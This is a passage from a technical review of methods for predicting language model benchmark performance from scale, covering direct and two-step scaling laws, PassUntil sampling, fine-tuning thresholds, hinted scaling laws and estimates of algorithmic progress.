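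Bhagia and colleagues could therefore predict MMLU to within a point at 200 times the ladder's compute in one format, but had no warning of a jump at six times the ladder's compute in the letter format. Since all the tasks rose together, the models probably acquired the ability to answer with a letter rather than knowledge of eight subjects. Du and colleagues' loss threshold and the effect of answer format in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, both described earlier, point to the same difficulty. Bhagia and colleagues could fit a curve for the letter format only by using checkpoints of the target models saved after the jump.

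### Does the direct law do better?

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the two-step procedure is the problem, because the second step magnifies any error in the first. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted curves to those that used between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the performance of models that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 tasks, the direct power law had an average error of 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. In their comparison of methods, the direct law had an error of 1.5 points, while the two versions of the two-step procedure had errors of 4.4 and 4.7.

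They also tried the broken scaling law of Caballero and colleagues, with one bend. It fitted the small models more closely than the plain power law did, but its predictions for the larger models were slightly less accurate on average. Each formula was more accurate on six of the 12 tasks. A close fit to existing data is therefore weak evidence that a curve will predict larger models accurately.

A year earlier, Bhagia and colleagues had got a different result when they merged their two formulas into one. The forecasts got worse on four of the eight tasks, including MMLU, and better on the other four. Their merged formula had seven constants to fit to 16 models, which had very different amounts of text per parameter. The Apple researchers fitted two constants to many more models, all with the same ratio of text to parameters, and predicted about a thirtieth as far ahead. The direct law seems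 the better choice for short-range forecasts with many models to fit, but this comparison doesn't show that it would keep its advantage at 200 times the compute.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. A forecaster therefore can't use the law until the ability has begun to show.

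On GSM8K, the reported errors imply that the larger models solved about 58% of the problems, so a miss of 5.6 points is tolerable. The line that Cobbe and colleagues drew in 2021 would put models of that size at 25% at most. A tenth of the Apple models' training text was mathematical reasoning, which, together with other changes to the recipe, raised the score by more than 30 points. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on general web text, the models stayed at chance on mathematics and code, so there was no curve to extend.

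### The probability of wrong answers

To find out why accuracy is so much harder to predict than loss, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how loss is converted into accuracy on multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Using five model families, they measured how closely the score on each question rose with training compute.

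The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC-Challenge, this quantity had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting the logarithm back to a probability doesn't change the ranking of the models. The next step divides the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, which reduced the share of questions with a correlation that high to about 40%. The last step gives 1 if the right answer has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, which weakened the correlation further.

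Multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. If a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4 and splits the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is correct. If one wrong option gets the whole remaining 0.6, the model is incorrect, even though the right answer's probability is unchanged. A model can also go from correct to incorrect while its loss on the right answer falls. This happens if the right answer's probability rises from 0.1% to 1% while a wrong answer's rises from 0.05% to 2%.

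Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations do not average out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only when a wrong option is close to overtaking the right answer. The Brier score had removed the apparent jumps in the 2023 paper on scoring artefacts, but they found that it does not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

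As a remedy, they propose forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. It is unclear whether this would work, because they have shown only that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, with a spread of several orders of magnitude. Bhagia and colleagues tried a cruder version, replacing the loss on the right answer with one that took all the options into account. Their relative error on MMLU rose from about 1% to between 18% and 20%, though it fell on a few other tasks.

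This diagnosis applies to multiple-choice tests, where the listed options compete. For tests like GSM8K, where the model writes out its own answer, the p^k argument about tasks with many steps is more relevant.

### Easy and hard questions

Opposite trends on easy and hard questions may also explain some flat curves. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted the questions in several emergent tasks by difficulty, then plotted performance against scale. Performance on the hard questions first fell and later recovered. On the easy ones it rose, fell back, and then improved steadily. These trends initially cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions started to rise again.

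The U-shape plausibly arises because a very weak model guesses, a somewhat better one chooses the tempting wrong answer, and a good one rejects it.

A flat average score can hide opposing trends on easy and hard questions, which is more encouraging for forecasters than most of the evidence on emergence. Wu and Lo fitted the two groups of questions separately, using only models below the threshold, and combined the curves to predict where performance would jump. The method needs models large enough to show these trends, because sorting the questions doesn't help if every model is guessing on all of them.

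### How often the curves fit at all

Researchers who propose a scaling law naturally show tasks on which it works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data for the full set of tasks and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. In the rest, it stayed flat, jumped, got worse with scale, or was too noisy to follow any simple curve. Changing an apparently harmless choice, such as which text they used to measure the loss, could make a predictable task unpredictable or reverse which of two training datasets was better.

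The contrast with Krajewski and colleagues' results on 12 tasks is smaller than it looks. They chose popular tests, dropped runs that scored near chance, and included mathematics and code in the training text so that those abilities would appear. Under these conditions, the curves predicted correctly over a factor of nearly seven. For a task picked for its importance, a forecaster should expect something closer to Lourie and colleagues' figure.

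*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the results of many released models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far in training and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks its average error was about 2.0 points, compared with 3.3 for a conventional S-curve, and it also worked for model families that were not in its training data. It can learn that accuracy on some tasks plateaus or declines, which no single formula captures. But it learns this from trained models, so it has no examples at sizes that nobody has trained.

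### Distances checked and distances needed

| Study | Procedure | Compute beyond the largest fitted model | Prediction | Error | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | direct | 1,000 times | one group of programming problems | very close on the published graph | the 15 hardest problems |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | two steps | 10 times | overall scores on two collections | 6 points | single tasks, assessed separately |
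| Gadre and colleagues, 2024 | two steps | 20 times | average over 17 tasks | a few per cent | tasks that a small model could not do |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 2024 | two steps | 200 times | eight single tasks | 4.2 points, at worst 11.1 | two erratic tasks, and answers by letter |
| Krajewski and colleagues, 2025 | direct | 6.7 times | 12 single tasks | 2.0 points, at worst 5.6 | runs within 5 points of chance |

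Cobbe and colleagues' forecast extends parameters by a factor of 57,000. If the amount of text stays at GPT-3's level, compute grows by the same factor, which is 57 times the longest distance in the table. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows by a factor of about 4 × 10^10. The gap is wider in parameters alone, since the model ladder covered one tenfold increase and the forecast covers nearly five. The forecast of 10^35 parameters for MATH covers 26 tenfold increases.

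Good backtest results at the distances in the table would not narrow these forecasts much. For the MATH forecast, a straight line through the two GPT-2 scores gives 10^35 parameters, the direct power law gives about 3 × 10^23, and an S-curve gives 10^19. But for a model a thousand times larger than the largest GPT-2, all three curves predict scores within 2 points of one another, which is about the average error of the most accurate method in the table.

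## Experiments that reveal an ability in models too small to show it

The backtests worked only on tasks that small models could already partly do. When every model that can be trained scores zero, there is no trend to fit, so experimenters have to create one by changing the test or the model until scores rise above zero. They then measure how the scores depend on both the change and the model's scale, and extrapolate back to the original conditions. Researchers have tried this by sampling huge numbers of answers, training small models on the task, and showing them part of the solution.

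### Sampling until an answer passes

A model that scores zero on 100 questions may be unable to do any of them, or it may succeed once in 10,000 attempts. To tell the difference, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, simply keep sampling. In their procedure, PassUntil, a model answers the same question again and again until r of its answers pass. If that takes K answers, the estimated success rate is

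PU = r / K

They set r as low as 1 or 2 to save compute, and stop at 10^5 answers if too few have passed (10^4 on programming problems). They prove that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the pass rate, but with so few passes it is too high on average, because an early lucky pass has a large effect. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and r is 1, the average estimate is nearly 7 in 1,000. The bias is proportionally larger at lower rates, so it inflates the estimates for the weakest models most.

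The measured rates should follow a simple law. The probability of writing a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is the sum of their losses. If each of these losses falls towards zero as the same power of the parameter count N, then

−log PU = c / N^α

where c and α are constants for each task. This is the formula behind the GPT-4 forecast, with parameters in place of compute.

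Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models each, one on code and the other on code and general text. Each series ranged from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted the law to the six smaller models in each series and predicted the success rate of the largest, first with one curve for the whole test and then with a separate curve for each question.

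| Task | Actual rate | Predicted, one curve | Predicted, a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code models | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text models | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best result, highlighted in the paper's abstract, is a relative error of 0.05% on HumanEval. The same method was 19% off on Emoji Movie, so the near-perfect match on HumanEval was partly luck. Still, predicting success rates to within a fifth is impressive when they are too low for ordinary testing to detect.

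But the forecasts did not extend far. The largest model used only 2.5 times as much compute as the next largest, and it still failed more than 99% of the time on two of the three tasks. Nobody has checked whether the curves remain accurate up to the point where a user would notice the ability. The fitted curve for the code models reaches 50% on HumanEval at about 280 billion parameters, over 100 times the size of the largest model trained.

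Sampling also quickly becomes impractical as accuracy per step falls. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.9 solves a 100-step problem about once in 38,000 attempts, which is within the limit of 10^5. At a probability of 0.8, it needs about five billion attempts.

At such low rates, a pass may not reflect any ability. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 Emoji Movie questions because the titles were common words, such as *It* and *Big*, which small models produced by accident about as often as large ones did. They also removed three date questions whose answers could be copied from the text. They chose the questions by reading them, without using the largest model's results, but a forecaster has to find every such question in advance. The method can't yet be used on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide such small effects.

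### Curves that speed up

Some tasks measured with PassUntil did not follow the law. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model sees four examples of an odd rule, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and has to apply it. If a task follows the law, plotting log(−log PU) against log N gives a straight line with slope −α. On five of the eight tasks the line bent downward, which means performance improved faster with model size than the law predicts. On the other three, the smallest models did not pass once in 10^5 samples, which left too few points to judge. Each test had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

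They show that multi-step reasoning cannot explain this acceleration. If every step follows the law at its own speed, the hardest steps eventually hold back the whole answer, and the curve slows down. (This doesn't contradict the argument that multi-step scoring makes ordinary accuracy jump. A jump in accuracy can be a straight line on their graph.)

They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that the most successful one determines the result. Suppose one mechanism has −log PU = 5/N^0.1 and another has 50/N^0.5, where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 10 billion parameters, the first succeeds 1.9% of the time and the second about once in seven million attempts. A forecaster would see only the first and predict 14% at 10 trillion parameters. But the second overtakes it at about 316 billion and reaches 61% at 10 trillion.

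A curve that assumes two mechanisms fitted the five tasks better than the simple law, as expected, since its formula has more constants. Hu and colleagues call their test of this idea superficial. They also warn that any curve fitted to early progress might fail if a stronger mechanism that nobody has noticed takes over. Better measurement therefore helps with an ability that is present but rare, but not with a mechanism whose success rate is still too low to sample.

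### Training small models on the task

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models, training them further on examples of a particular task, instead of changing the test. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, this happens at an even smaller scale.

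They describe the point where scores start to rise with a bent line:

score = b + a × max(η − L, 0)

L is the model's loss on general text, b is the score from guessing, a is the slope, and η is the threshold loss, as in the work of Du and colleagues. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

η(n) = h + k × (log n)^m

The constants h, k and m come from fitting both formulas together to the results of many fine-tuning runs. Predicting the threshold without fine-tuning would mean setting n to zero, but the formula uses the logarithm of n, which is undefined at zero. Snell and colleagues therefore set n to the number of examples in the ordinary prompt, which is five for MMLU. Other small values of n gave similar results. The smallest useful fine-tuning sets had a few hundred examples, so the formula has to be extrapolated from there down to about five.

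The researchers used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Models of different sizes but equal loss performed about equally well, even after fine-tuning, so unfinished versions of the 3-billion-parameter model could substitute for a series of smaller models. The researchers fitted the formulas to six to nine of these versions, all of which performed at or near chance without fine-tuning, and used the two larger models to find the true threshold.

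| Test | Error in the threshold loss | True value within the 90% range? | Longest successful forecast, in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.041 | no | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.022 | yes | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 0.064 | no | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | yes | 1.9 times |

The errors come from fits that use all versions of the small model. For the last column, they left out the most capable versions to see how early a forecast could succeed. The results support their claim that they can predict emergence "in some cases" for models trained with up to four times more compute.

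A forecast counted as successful if its error was below 0.1 in loss. This limit is generous, because 0.1 is the whole gap between the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family, which trained on different text. By that measure, a successful forecast could be wrong by a factor of 2.6 in compute, which is not much less than the factor it extrapolates over. However, most of the errors in the table are well below 0.1.

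The fits also depended heavily on which results were included. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last version of the small model raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985, which makes the forecast useless. Snell and colleagues had fine-tuned on two random subsets of each size, and using only one per size raised the MMLU error from 0.041 to 0.244.

Snell and colleagues also forecast how large a LLaMA 2 model would have to be to start solving the difficult programming problems in APPS, but nobody has tested this forecast. The existing LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of the problems, with the 70-billion-parameter model scoring 0.16%. After fine-tuning three sizes of LLaMA 2 on parts of the APPS training set, the researchers predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They converted this loss into a parameter count with a scaling law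 fitted to four LLaMA 2 models and got about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Another standard way of estimating the uncertainty gave 225 to 830 billion.

Both ranges are probably too narrow. They leave out the uncertainty in converting loss to size. For example, using a straight line through the losses of the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models would lower the 325-billion estimate to about 250 billion. The same method's 90% ranges also missed the true threshold on two of the four tests above.

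The forecast also applies only to models trained on LLaMA 2's training text, which reportedly contained little code. A model trained on more code could solve APPS problems at a much smaller size without contradicting the forecast. Snell and colleagues made use of this dependence on training text by comparing two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text. From the small models alone, they correctly predicted which version would beat chance on MMLU first.

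### Showing part of the solution

The longest forecast of this kind comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make a test easier by a controlled amount, the hint level H, where H = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. At H = 0.4, the model sees the first 40%.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random share of its words. At H = 0.4, 40% of the words are visible.
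- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a score, or logit. The experimenters add H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test, then sample from the total.

They remove the final answer from the solutions in the first two methods, so that a model cannot simply copy it.

For each kind of hint, they fit one formula to all the models and all the hint levels:

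accuracy = max(F, b + (a − b) × σ(β₁S + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

S is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of parameter count when compute is unknown. The function σ is an S-curve, a and b are its upper and lower limits, and F is a floor that keeps accuracy flat until the curve rises above it. This formula is called a floored sigmoid. The sum β₁S + β₂H matters most because it makes hints (H) and scale interchangeable. Adding one unit of hint has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in scale, and this ratio is the same for every model.

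### A forecast worked through

The figures below are invented to show the calculation, because van Adrichem and colleagues do not report their fitted constants. For simplicity, the S-curve runs from 0 to 100%, with no floor.

| Training compute | No hint | Half the words visible | Three quarters visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 0.1% | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.4% | 18.2% | 62.2% |

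Without a hint, both scores are too close to zero to be very useful. One can fit straight lines to the hinted scores after converting them to log-odds (with natural logarithms). For the smaller model, the log-odds are −3.0 with half the words visible and −1.0 with three quarters. For the larger model, they are −1.5 and 0.5.

Ten times the compute adds 1.5 at either hint level, so β₁ = 1.5. Giving either model another quarter of the words adds 2.0, so giving it all the words would add 8, and β₂ = 8.

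To predict an unhinted model with 10^23 FLOP, start from the larger model with half the words visible:

Log-odds with the hint: −1.5

Remove the hint: −1.5 − 0.5 × 8 = −5.5

Add three tenfold increases in compute: −5.5 + 3 × 1.5 = −1.0

The forecast accuracy is 26.9%, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.0. Providing half the solution had the same effect as about 2.7 tenfold increases in compute (4.0/1.5).

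The result is sensitive to the exchange rate. The hinted scores show how much accuracy the words add between one half and three quarters, but the forecast also depends on how much they add in the first half. If words in that range were worth 7 per unit instead of 8, the forecast would be 38%, and if they were worth 9, it would be 18%.

### The Delphi test

van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on Delphi, an openly released ladder of models with 12 levels of compute from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters. On GSM8K, every model below 10^22 FLOP solved 2% of the problems or fewer, and the model with 10^23 solved 25.9%. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, with the full solution in its prompt.

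With logit mixing, a law fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP predicted the top score to within 3 points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Hints therefore gave a good forecast across a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, on a task where the small models showed almost no ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast covered the same increase but had to leave out the hardest problems.

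The forecast still has only one target, a single training run. The experimenters trained three models with different random seeds at every lower level of compute but only one at 10^23, so nobody knows how much of the 25.9% score is due to chance. The extra seeds made the forecasts much more accurate. Over nine forecasts from different sets of small models, the average error was 3.3 points with all the seeds and 10.2 with only the original one at each level. Anyone who wants to copy the method therefore needs to train the series of smaller models several times with different seeds.

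Beyond a factor of ten in compute, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low, and truncation alone gave ones that were much too high. Their average was good because the errors cancelled, but there is no obvious reason they should cancel on another task.

van Adrichem and colleagues used this average for a wider test. They added four families of released models and two harder tests, AIME (a mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). The median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary S-curve. But the S-curve is an easy opponent here, since a curve fitted to scores near zero can go almost anywhere. Fitted to two Qwen2.5 models on AIME, it predicted close to 100% for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast missed by 3 points.

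Their main results also leave out two kinds of test. They drop tests on which every model in a family scored above zero, where ordinary methods may be good enough. They also drop tests on which every model scored zero, because they consider the prediction trivial. But it is trivial only with hindsight, since a forecaster who sees a row of zeros doesn't yet know whether the next model will score zero as well. Leaving out the all-zero tests makes it hard to tell how often hinting would raise a false alarm by predicting a rise that never came.

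### When help does not replace scale

Some kinds of help don't show how close a model is to solving a problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried giving the model the right answer with probability H and no help otherwise. Any model that scores zero unaided then scores 50% at H = 0.5, however close it is to solving the problem. They prove that if the hinted score depends only on the unhinted score, the hinted results can't improve a forecast. A useful hint has to help a model more when it is close to solving the problem than when it is far from it.

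Some forms of help benefit small models more than large ones. When the researchers used logit mixing on the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models beat larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The small models favored their top tokens only weakly, so the teacher's logits changed the outcome more easily. With H = 1, the teacher's choice prevailed in 51% of disagreements with the half-billion-parameter model but only 37% with the 7-billion one. Rescaling the teacher's logits mostly fixed this and cut the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose the correction after seeing the problem.

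Models can also be too weak to use a hint. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% under truncation, even when given the entire solution except the final answer. The exchange rate between compute and hints was also least steady among the smallest models, where the forecast depends on it most. With masking on Delphi, extra compute replaced less of the hint for these models, near the floor, than the formula assumes.

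A hint can mislead more badly if it supplies a skill that the model lacks. For example, some problems need one clever idea followed by a calculation. A model might never find the idea, but finish the calculation 60% of the time when given it. If the hint reveals the idea with probability H, the model scores 30% at H = 0.5 and 45% at H = 0.75. An S-curve through those two scores predicts about 10% with no hint, but the true figure is zero. Measuring that zero would not necessarily reveal the error, because the floor in the formula allows for models whose scores have not started to rise. Larger models would calculate better and raise the hinted scores, so the forecast would rise with scale even if no model ever found the idea.

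Fine-tuning has the same weakness. Snell and colleagues do not know whether it speeds up the learning of an ability or only brings out one that is already there. On MMLU, a very restricted form of fine-tuning shifted the threshold about as much as adjusting all the parameters freely, while optimising the prompt alone hardly shifted it. The first result fits the view that the models already had most of the ability and mainly had to learn the answer format, but even a small change to the parameters may teach more than the format. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be less effective for tasks that combine many skills, such as working independently on a computer.

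Repeated sampling may measure something other than ordinary accuracy, even though it doesn't give a model any skill it lacks. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven very weak models on Humanity's Last Exam by average accuracy and by how often at least one of 50 attempts succeeded. The two rankings were almost unrelated. When they treated the number of attempts as a kind of hint, their forecasts were generally better than those of the ordinary S-curve but worse than those based on partial solutions.

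### Tasks without a solution to show

Each method needs something from outside the small models. PassUntil needs a reliable way to check answers, and its forecasts for individual hard questions also used the loss on a reference answer. Fine-tuning needs at least hundreds of examples, and hints need a correct solution to every problem.

GSM8K already had human-written solutions. For the harder tests, van Adrichem and colleagues had to get solutions from some of the strongest models available. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for AIME, and GPT-5.5 for Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only 176 of the 2,500 questions in that exam, partly because they required a correct solution from GPT-5.5. They were therefore forecasting when weaker models would solve problems that a stronger model could already solve. They expect it to become harder to build tests that have verified solutions and that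 the best models haven't already mastered.

Other methods that use stronger models as a reference have the same limit, because a developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use. An earlier Delphi forecast by Will Held predicted accuracy from loss on the solutions, and used outside models, some of them better than the target, to estimate how the two relate. When van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this procedure without the outside models, it predicted almost zero accuracy at every size.

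These experiments can still cover tasks that people can do and models can't, such as APPS for LLaMA 2, because people can write the examples. But nobody can write a worked solution to a problem that no person or machine has solved, and testing for a dangerous ability would require someone to produce working examples of the danger first. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could replay the start of a successful attempt at a long computer task, but they have not tested this or tried hints in safety evaluations.

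These experiments are also relevant to claims that an ability requires a certain model size. If a small model writes one correct program in 10,000 attempts and a computer can test them all, its user can already get correct programs by generating and testing about 10,000 attempts for each. If training on a few hundred examples lets a smaller model show the ability, anyone with those examples can use the smaller model. A forecast of the size at which models will show the ability without such help applies only to one way of training and using them, and the help used to make the forecast may itself be a better way.

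The Delphi ladder stops at 10^23 FLOP. A model with 10^16 parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 10^34 FLOP, so an exchange rate measured on that ladder would have to hold over a further 10^11-fold increase in compute. In the worked example, an error of 0.1 in β₁ moves the forecast at 10^23 FLOP from 27% to 33%. For a harder task with a forecast of 50% at 10^34 FLOP, the same error would move the forecast to 80%, even if the formula were exactly right.

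## Comparing released models, and converting better methods into equivalent size

The methods so far need a series of models trained with one recipe, which few researchers can afford. Companies and universities have already released hundreds of models, and comparing them costs little, but it is hard to separate the effect of scale from the effect of recipe. Training compute alone isn't enough to do so. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 31% of the MMLU exam questions correctly. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, answered 58% correctly with about a seventeenth of BLOOM's training compute.

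### A few components behind many benchmarks

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected these scores and those of 75 other base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The 77 models belong to 21 families, such as Meta's Llama 2, whose members share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The eight benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and other languages.

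The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores, called components, that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first is close to an overall average, the second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

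Two formulas connect compute to these components, and the components to a new task:

S = θ × log C + ν

accuracy = σ(β · S + α)

S stands for a model's three component scores, C for its training compute and σ for the usual S-curve. The constants θ and ν differ between families and describe how efficiently each family's training recipe turns compute into capability. β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

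For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the second formula to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used for the smallest Llama 2 model, and used it to predict the performance of the other 30. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks they lowered the cut-off to a quarter, because too many of the weaker models were already close to perfect.

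The predictions closely matched the stronger models' results and were much more accurate than predictions from curves fitted to compute. With dozens of models instead of five, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth S-curves. The fit was worse for translation into the phonetic alphabet, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks measures anything similar.

They also predicted how well models work as agents, which take many actions in a row to complete a task. They held out the best tenth of the models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. Forecasts based on much weaker models were accurate, and programming ability was among the most important inputs. But one or two models are a small test, and when the researchers held out a fifth of the models instead, the forecasts were somewhat low.

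Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The forecasts for the emergent tasks were accurate, but those for GSM8K without written working were slightly off.

The largest of the 30 held-out models had 75 times the compute of the cut-off, and Llama 3.1 had over 400 times. But each forecast starts from the large model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, so someone must already have trained that model. To forecast an untrained model, a researcher would first have to extrapolate S from compute within one family, usually from three to five models. That line can't continue forever, because S is a weighted sum of accuracies, and accuracy can't exceed 100%.

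### The best score for a given amount of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer with a fixed compute budget could reach after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. They used about 5,000 existing models, mostly from a public leaderboard, and evaluated about 2,400 more themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve relating pretraining compute to the score that 98% of models should not exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, that score is 83% on IFEval (following precise instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

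Zhang and colleagues tested how long such a boundary lasts by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitting the curve on one period and testing it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is easy to pass, because the share can't exceed 100% and so even a boundary that is far too high would be within two points. A second measure, which penalises boundaries that are too high, was also stable. But even a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 points on average, against 2.2 for the S-curve. The last three periods were also only three months long. And because they compared models only where the two periods' ranges of compute overlapped, the result provides little evidence about models larger than those in the fit.

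The boundary moved most on MATH, where newer models kept exceeding it. Among models released up to March 2026, the rise came mainly at high compute. In a separate analysis by parameter count, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose over the whole dataset from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that probably reflects extra compute, since developers now train small models on far more text. Still, the gains came within four years, so the low early scores were not proof that hard mathematics needs a much larger model.

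An average across released models is easier to compute but harder to interpret. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that each tenfold increase in compute came with about 17 more points on the hardest MATH problems, and about 12 more on GPQA's hardest set for models above 10^24 FLOP. But larger models also tend to be newer, and newer models did better than older ones with the same compute, so these gains reflect better methods as well as scale.

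### A model that nobody trained

Ruan and colleagues also used their law to estimate how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match some other model. If the other model is strong enough, the estimate is for a Llama 2 model that Meta never built. Estimates of effective compute apply the same method to progress in general, by asking how much compute an old training recipe would need to match newer models. Cobbe and colleagues made a similar comparison when they found that a verifier was equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size.

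*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) builds the idea into the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues by replacing the parameter count N and the training tokens D with larger, "effective" values:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the new model, Y₀ is the year of the old recipe, and g and h are yearly growth rates. The formulas assume that a year of progress multiplies effective size by the same factor for models of all sizes.

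Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods three years newer than an old recipe. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, the old recipe would need r³ × 10^25 FLOP to match it. At 20 tokens per parameter, the new model has about 290 billion parameters. The old-recipe model would need only √(r³) times as many, because its training text grows by the same factor.

| Assumed gain per year | Gain over three years | Compute for the old recipe (FLOP) | Parameters for the old recipe | Years to gain a factor of 24 million |
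|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 1.5 trillion | 15 |
| 6 times | 216 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.2 trillion | 9.5 |
| 16 times | 4,096 | 4.1 × 10^28 | 18 trillion | 6.1 |
| 60 times | 216,000 | 2.2 × 10^30 | 130 trillion | 4.2 |

All four yearly gains come from published estimates. With the lowest gain, the imaginary model takes about half as much compute as Grok 4. With the highest, it takes about ten times more than Epoch AI's central estimate for the largest run possible by 2030. The last column shows how long better methods would take, if compute stopped growing, to close the gap between Grok 4 and a model with 10^16 parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

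### Why the estimates disagree

The estimate of about 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, cites two similar estimates: a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about 3 from a study of prices.

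Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6 from benchmark scores. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Then they assumed

capability = k × ln C + b

where k is the benefit of compute and b the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, in compute.

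The result depends heavily on k. Using only the second Llama generation gives 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. A low k raises the estimate for two reasons, because better methods must then explain more of the observed progress and each unit of that progress takes more compute to match. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50, which also allows for statistical uncertainty.

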